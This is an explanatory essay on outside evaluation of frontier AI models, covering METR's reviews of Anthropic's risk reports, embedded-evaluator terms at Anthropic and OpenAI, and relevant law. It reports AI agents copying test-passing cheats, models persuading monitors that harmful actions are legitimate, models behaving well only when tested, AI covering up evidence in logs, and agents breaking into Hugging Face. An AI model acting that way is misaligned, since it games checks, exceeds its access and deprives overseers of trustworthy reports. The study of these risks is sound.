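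An AI reviewer that reads the code instead of relying on the tests can catch nearly all cheats, but the rejected code can still show other agents how to pass the test. Vaid added such a reviewer, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, although nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". Withdrawing an approval also had a limited effect, as a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%.

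These results suggest keeping rejected work out of the shared record, or at least not displaying the code. Warnings from honest teammates also helped if they came early. After a teammate named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% once the record showed it as accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six others. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

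Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the behaviour varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model cheats less may depend on the task.

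## Outside evaluators at AI companies

Before a company uses a new model, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough, which is a much broader judgement than reviewing a single change to AI-written code. The company is the builder, and it has an interest in finding the model safe because delay costs money and rivals are close behind. Some companies therefore let outside evaluators examine the claim that a model is safe enough. One is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

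Much of its work concerns misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls an AI system misaligned when it behaves differently from how its developers or users intended. This can be trivial, as when a model advises someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. It is far more worrying when a model lies to people to serve some deeper goal, especially if the model is used inside the company that is training its successor.

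### A claim without an agreed test

In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney, but nobody has an equivalent check for misalignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove cleanly.

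Evaluators also learn little about rare disasters from ordinary testing. If a model gets 3,000 chances to misbehave and never does, the evaluator can be about 95% confident, by the same formula as for an auditor's sample of invoices, that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But if the company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, a rate just below one in 1,000 still means nearly 1,000 failures a month, and one of them might be serious.

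Evaluators who test a model assume that it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so running more tests of the same kind won't help. The company therefore has to use whatever evidence it has to argue that its model is safe enough, and the evaluator has to judge that argument.

### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

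Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument over 186 pages. The part on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls Model 2, and rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, and that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm. It thinks severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects little harm from it.

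Anthropic claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from a misaligned model, though it is less sure of this for pervasive misalignment. Its remaining claims are that it has considered the right threats and that there is little risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, an extreme case of same-model review because the assessment was about Claude.

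Several of these claims depend on how well a model can hide what it is doing. A model that is good at hiding could pass the alignment tests and also evade the monitoring, so both safeguards would fail together, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Misjudging this ability would therefore damage much of the argument.

### Why METR agreed, and why it was not reassured

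In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public version. This was a primed check, since METR started from the builder's own account. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says Anthropic's comments led to clearer wording and better methodology but changed no conclusions.

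METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training. That reason becomes less reliable as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might continue to work.

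Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". One reason was the benchmark for secret abilities, which Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade the system that monitors its use inside the company. METR considered this a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because the benchmark left out some obvious tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article for a Japanese news site, that models have since used such tactics in real incidents.

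The incidents also weakened another of the eight claims. Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that the developer doesn't know about, was unlikely to cause trouble. Some of the incidents fitted that description, and METR thought they cast doubt on the whole line of reasoning, not just on the estimate for one kind of case.

The private material made METR more pessimistic. It included real examples of worrying behaviour by models and showed how the monitoring had responded. METR rated two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public evidence implied. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and add to its list of dangers the possibility of an AI system corrupting the company's own safety decisions. It also recommended that people attack the monitoring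 system from end to end to find its gaps.

METR was also not confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and the company's methods give a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. After a "low" result, the evaluator's suspicion should fall only to about 6.6%. METR's review could hardly do much better than the report, because the report was its only source of information about Anthropic. METR's agreement was a judgement about what the models could do, and treating it as a clean audit opinion would be a mistake.

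### What changed when METR saw more

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about a different risk, that AI systems might take over research and development and so speed up progress dangerously. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, and cited a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey's sample was small and its answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

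METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. A reviewer who had only Anthropic's paper would have had to reject the claim or take it on trust.

METR had far more information for its next review of the subject, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers had a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold, a level of ability meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

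A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

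The October review had no redactions but little access. The November assessment had much better access but large redactions. An evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out of the published version. Readers of the November assessment know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well. This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

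### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic set out new terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR employees company hardware, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. The six can therefore see how a model is trained and whether a safeguard works in practice, instead of testing a finished model from outside.

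They cannot see some information, including customer data, legally privileged advice and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture on the grounds that evaluators also work with its competitors, a leak would do great damage, and the details rarely matter for judging risk. It can approve exceptions. The six evaluators work under enforceable contracts and may not share what they learn with the rest of METR. Leaks are a reasonable worry, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

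Anthropic describes three levels of access. At the first, it decides what an evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may demand the removal of certain kinds of information. The evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator at the third level, which gives it employee-like access and the same publication rights as the second. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the October announcement suggests.

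Anthropic chooses its evaluators. It says they should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations, and that their funding should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on work of this kind. Anthropic has also been talking with METR and other nonprofits about a trial in which the evaluators would use their own money. METR can afford to do this, since its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

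### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Such a narrow test has an advantage over a general review, since a successful attack reveals a weakness without relying on anyone's account of how well the system works.

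| Independence | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | METR has its own funds. Anthropic pays Accenture, a separate evaluator, directly. | Clearest for METR, which has its own funds. |
| Managerial | Anthropic chose METR and decides what counts as redactable. METR can publish without approval. | OpenAI chose the assessors and agrees on the scope with each. It can redact and ask for delays. |
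| Technical | METR uses its own staff and analysis, but works with Anthropic's hardware and records. | Four organisations can bring different methods, each within its agreed scope. |

Technical independence may be harder to keep than it looks, because evaluators who read a company's logs rely on the company's tools for recording what its agents do. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect these tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. A log that an agent has altered would mislead both employees and an evaluator with employee-like access.

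Both companies have described rights for evaluators to look and to publish, but not to stop a release. A damning report could still embarrass a company into waiting. But Anthropic has also loosened its own commitments, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it for abandoning a promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

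### The case for working inside the company

The best argument for embedded evaluators is that private evidence has already changed METR's mind about Anthropic's monitoring. The FAA's engineers had no such access to Boeing's internal files on MCAS. Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between what an evaluator understands about its systems and what the company understands.

Outside reviews are also slow. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report and published its review in July. It received an unredacted copy and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. METR's review of the August report's misalignment section came out three months after the date the report applied to. An evaluator working in the company's offices could ask the same questions in an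 afternoon, and before the company decides to use a model.

An evaluator who works with several companies can also compare them, whereas a company's own safety team would find it hard to examine competitors from the inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents might start operating outside their developers' control.

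Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank supervisor works for an authority that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss.

### The case against

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and isn't truly independent, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges doubts that METR's staff could meet that standard.

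Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address some of this. METR can publish without permission and reveal how much access it received, so if Anthropic restricted that access, METR could say so publicly. But the social ties remain, and an evaluator who values a good working relationship may soften a judgement without noticing, much as researchers suggested of auditors after Enron. METR's own funding doesn't protect it from this, because it still needs the company's consent to do the work.

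Dependence on goodwill also affects the evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an early trial of this kind of review, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest. Its reviewers warned that the process would not withstand a developer trying to game it. Employee-like access should help because six people with their own logins can check many answers, although they will still struggle to find a document that nobody mentions.

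Scope is a problem even when companies are honest. An assessor who agrees to study one system may learn a lot about it and nothing about the company's other systems. In the October review, for example, METR found a danger missing from Anthropic's list, which it could do only because it was free to comment on the list.

The hardest objection to answer is that too few people are qualified. Evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can fail, and most people who understand this either work at AI companies or know many people who do. METR staff previously argued that companies' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. That argument was more convincing when METR had little access anywhere. It now has projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each needs people who can spend weeks or months inside a single company. Anthropic says it wants several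 evaluators at the highest level and is in early talks with other organisations. One is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

As a different kind of protection, Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists would then have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but not that they have interpreted difficult evidence correctly. Publication would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and would let companies copy one another's safety methods. She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as coming close to this standard, though METR did not publish the prompts it used.

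Anthropic instead wants evaluators to study what cannot be published and then share their reasoning and as much evidence as they can. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict when the same fact would help outsiders judge the risk and help a competitor build a stronger model. In the November assessment, Anthropic's wish to protect such facts prevailed, so readers got METR's conclusions but had to take on trust much of the reasoning that connected them to the evidence. Cotra thinks readers should not have to take that reasoning on trust.

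### What the law requires

Nearly everything described so far is voluntary. The closest thing to an obligation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, and it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

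The Act lets developers do their own evaluations. They can show that they comply by signing an EU code of practice from July 2025, but those who sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic because there are few qualified evaluators, but it means that a shortage of them relaxes the rule. Developers also still pick their evaluators, as factories in Gujarat picked their auditors before the experiment.

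California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their approach to third-party assessment. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

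Congress could replace such state laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, was a variation on the proposed Frontier Act. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than that Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Two recent agreements mention outside evaluation, but neither is legally binding. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines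 or common limits on risk.

Some proposals would change who authorises the evaluators. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. The government would set the goals and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to meet them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that developers gain some protection in court in return. Licensing would protect against unqualified evaluators, but developers that can choose among licensed firms could still look for the most lenient one.

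Anthropic's idea of a pooled fund would address how evaluators are paid but leave open who picks them. The Gujarat experiment changed both. A lottery for AI evaluators would have very few candidates today, and some would have to withdraw because they already work with the company or one of its rivals. Whoever was drawn would also need time to learn systems that change every few months. A public body could instead assign a team to each company for several years, like the bank supervisors Amodei mentions, but it would first have to hire or train enough people.
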